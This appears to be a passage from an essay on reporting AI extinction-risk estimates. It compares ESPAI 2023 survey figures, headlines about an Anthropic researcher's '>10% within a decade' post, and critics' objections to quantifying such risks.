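A typical headline might be "AI researchers see a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity." The published ESPAI 2023 figures support something more informative:

> AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. About half of those who answered a 2023 survey question put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or less. Almost half put it at 10% or more, and about one in twenty put it at 70% or more. Other researchers were asked about losing control of AI, and their median answer was 10%. About 15% of the people contacted took part. The figures are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

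The first two figures should be reported together because they describe the same 1,321 answers, yet "half of researchers say 5% or less" sounds reassuring and "almost half say 10% or more" sounds alarming. The longer version also includes disempowerment in the outcome and shows that a change of wording moved the median.

A technical note could also give the mean, 16.2%, and explain that the median belief is probably between 2.5% and 7.5% if people near the middle rounded to the nearest 5%. It should list each respondent's uncertainty about their own estimate as "not measured". The spread of the answers shows only how much respondents disagree, so it can't be used as a measure of that uncertainty.

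### "More than 10%" in the news

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning about the dangers of superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Within days the figure appeared in many news stories, not always in the same form.

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" but left the deadline out of its headline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030. Axios published a chart from the Delphi study in an article about how AI could kill everyone, where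 a reader could easily mistake the chart's 21.5% for a risk of extinction.

| Source | Number | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | All humans killed | Within a decade |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | All humans killed | 10 years |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | All humans killed | None |
| Shendruk | More than 10% | AI destroys humanity | 2030 |
| Axios, chart | 21.5% | Catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 |

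The difference between Hubinger's estimate and those of the experts surveyed by LEAP is larger than any of these changes. The experts' median probability of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 2%. Hubinger gave at least five times that probability to a much worse event with an earlier deadline. A reader who knew this could tell that Hubinger's estimate was high even among specialists, but not whether it was wrong.

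Critics object to giving a number at all. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from a senior researcher implies expertise and evidence, and that nobody has the relevant kind of either. Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks combining many such estimates only produces another baseless number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios.

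Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number. But "a serious risk" could mean 0.1% to one listener and 40% to another, and the phrase would have hidden how far apart Hubinger's and the LEAP panel's estimates are. A better response to the criticism is to say what a number is based on. "My personal guess is above 10%, and I have no model behind it" is as easy to say as a bare number and claims much less authority. Shendruk gives readers useful detail by charting the range of XPT answers in each group as well as the medians.

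### Would more detail bury the warning?

A page of caveats could make the danger sound like a dispute over survey methods, even if a lab's own researchers think there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone. Readers might remember only that the experts are unsure, and officials might take that uncertainty as a reason to wait. Karger and colleagues expect policymakers to want guidance on what to do now and to have little patience for a long list of measures.

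That is a good reason to keep some details out of the first sentence, but not to report only the median. In ESPAI, the median leaves out some of the most alarming results, including that one in twenty respondents gave 70% or more. A headline of "5%" hides these respondents as well as those who answered 0%. News reports can lead with the split in opinion and leave rounding bounds to a technical note. Researchers could test the effect by randomly showing readers the short or the long version of the ESPAI result, then asking what they remember and whether they support particular precautions.

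Detail also helps to show which decisions the warning supports. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, it doesn't matter whether the right summary is 2.5%, 5% or 16.2%. An official could ignore the choice of average and focus on whether experts' answers would fall a hundredfold in another question format, or are far too high for some other reason. If a much more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 10%, the choice of average matters a great deal, because the mean is above that threshold and the median is below it. AI Impacts recommends responding to its results with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. That analysis would cost little, so even a risk well below 5% would justify it.
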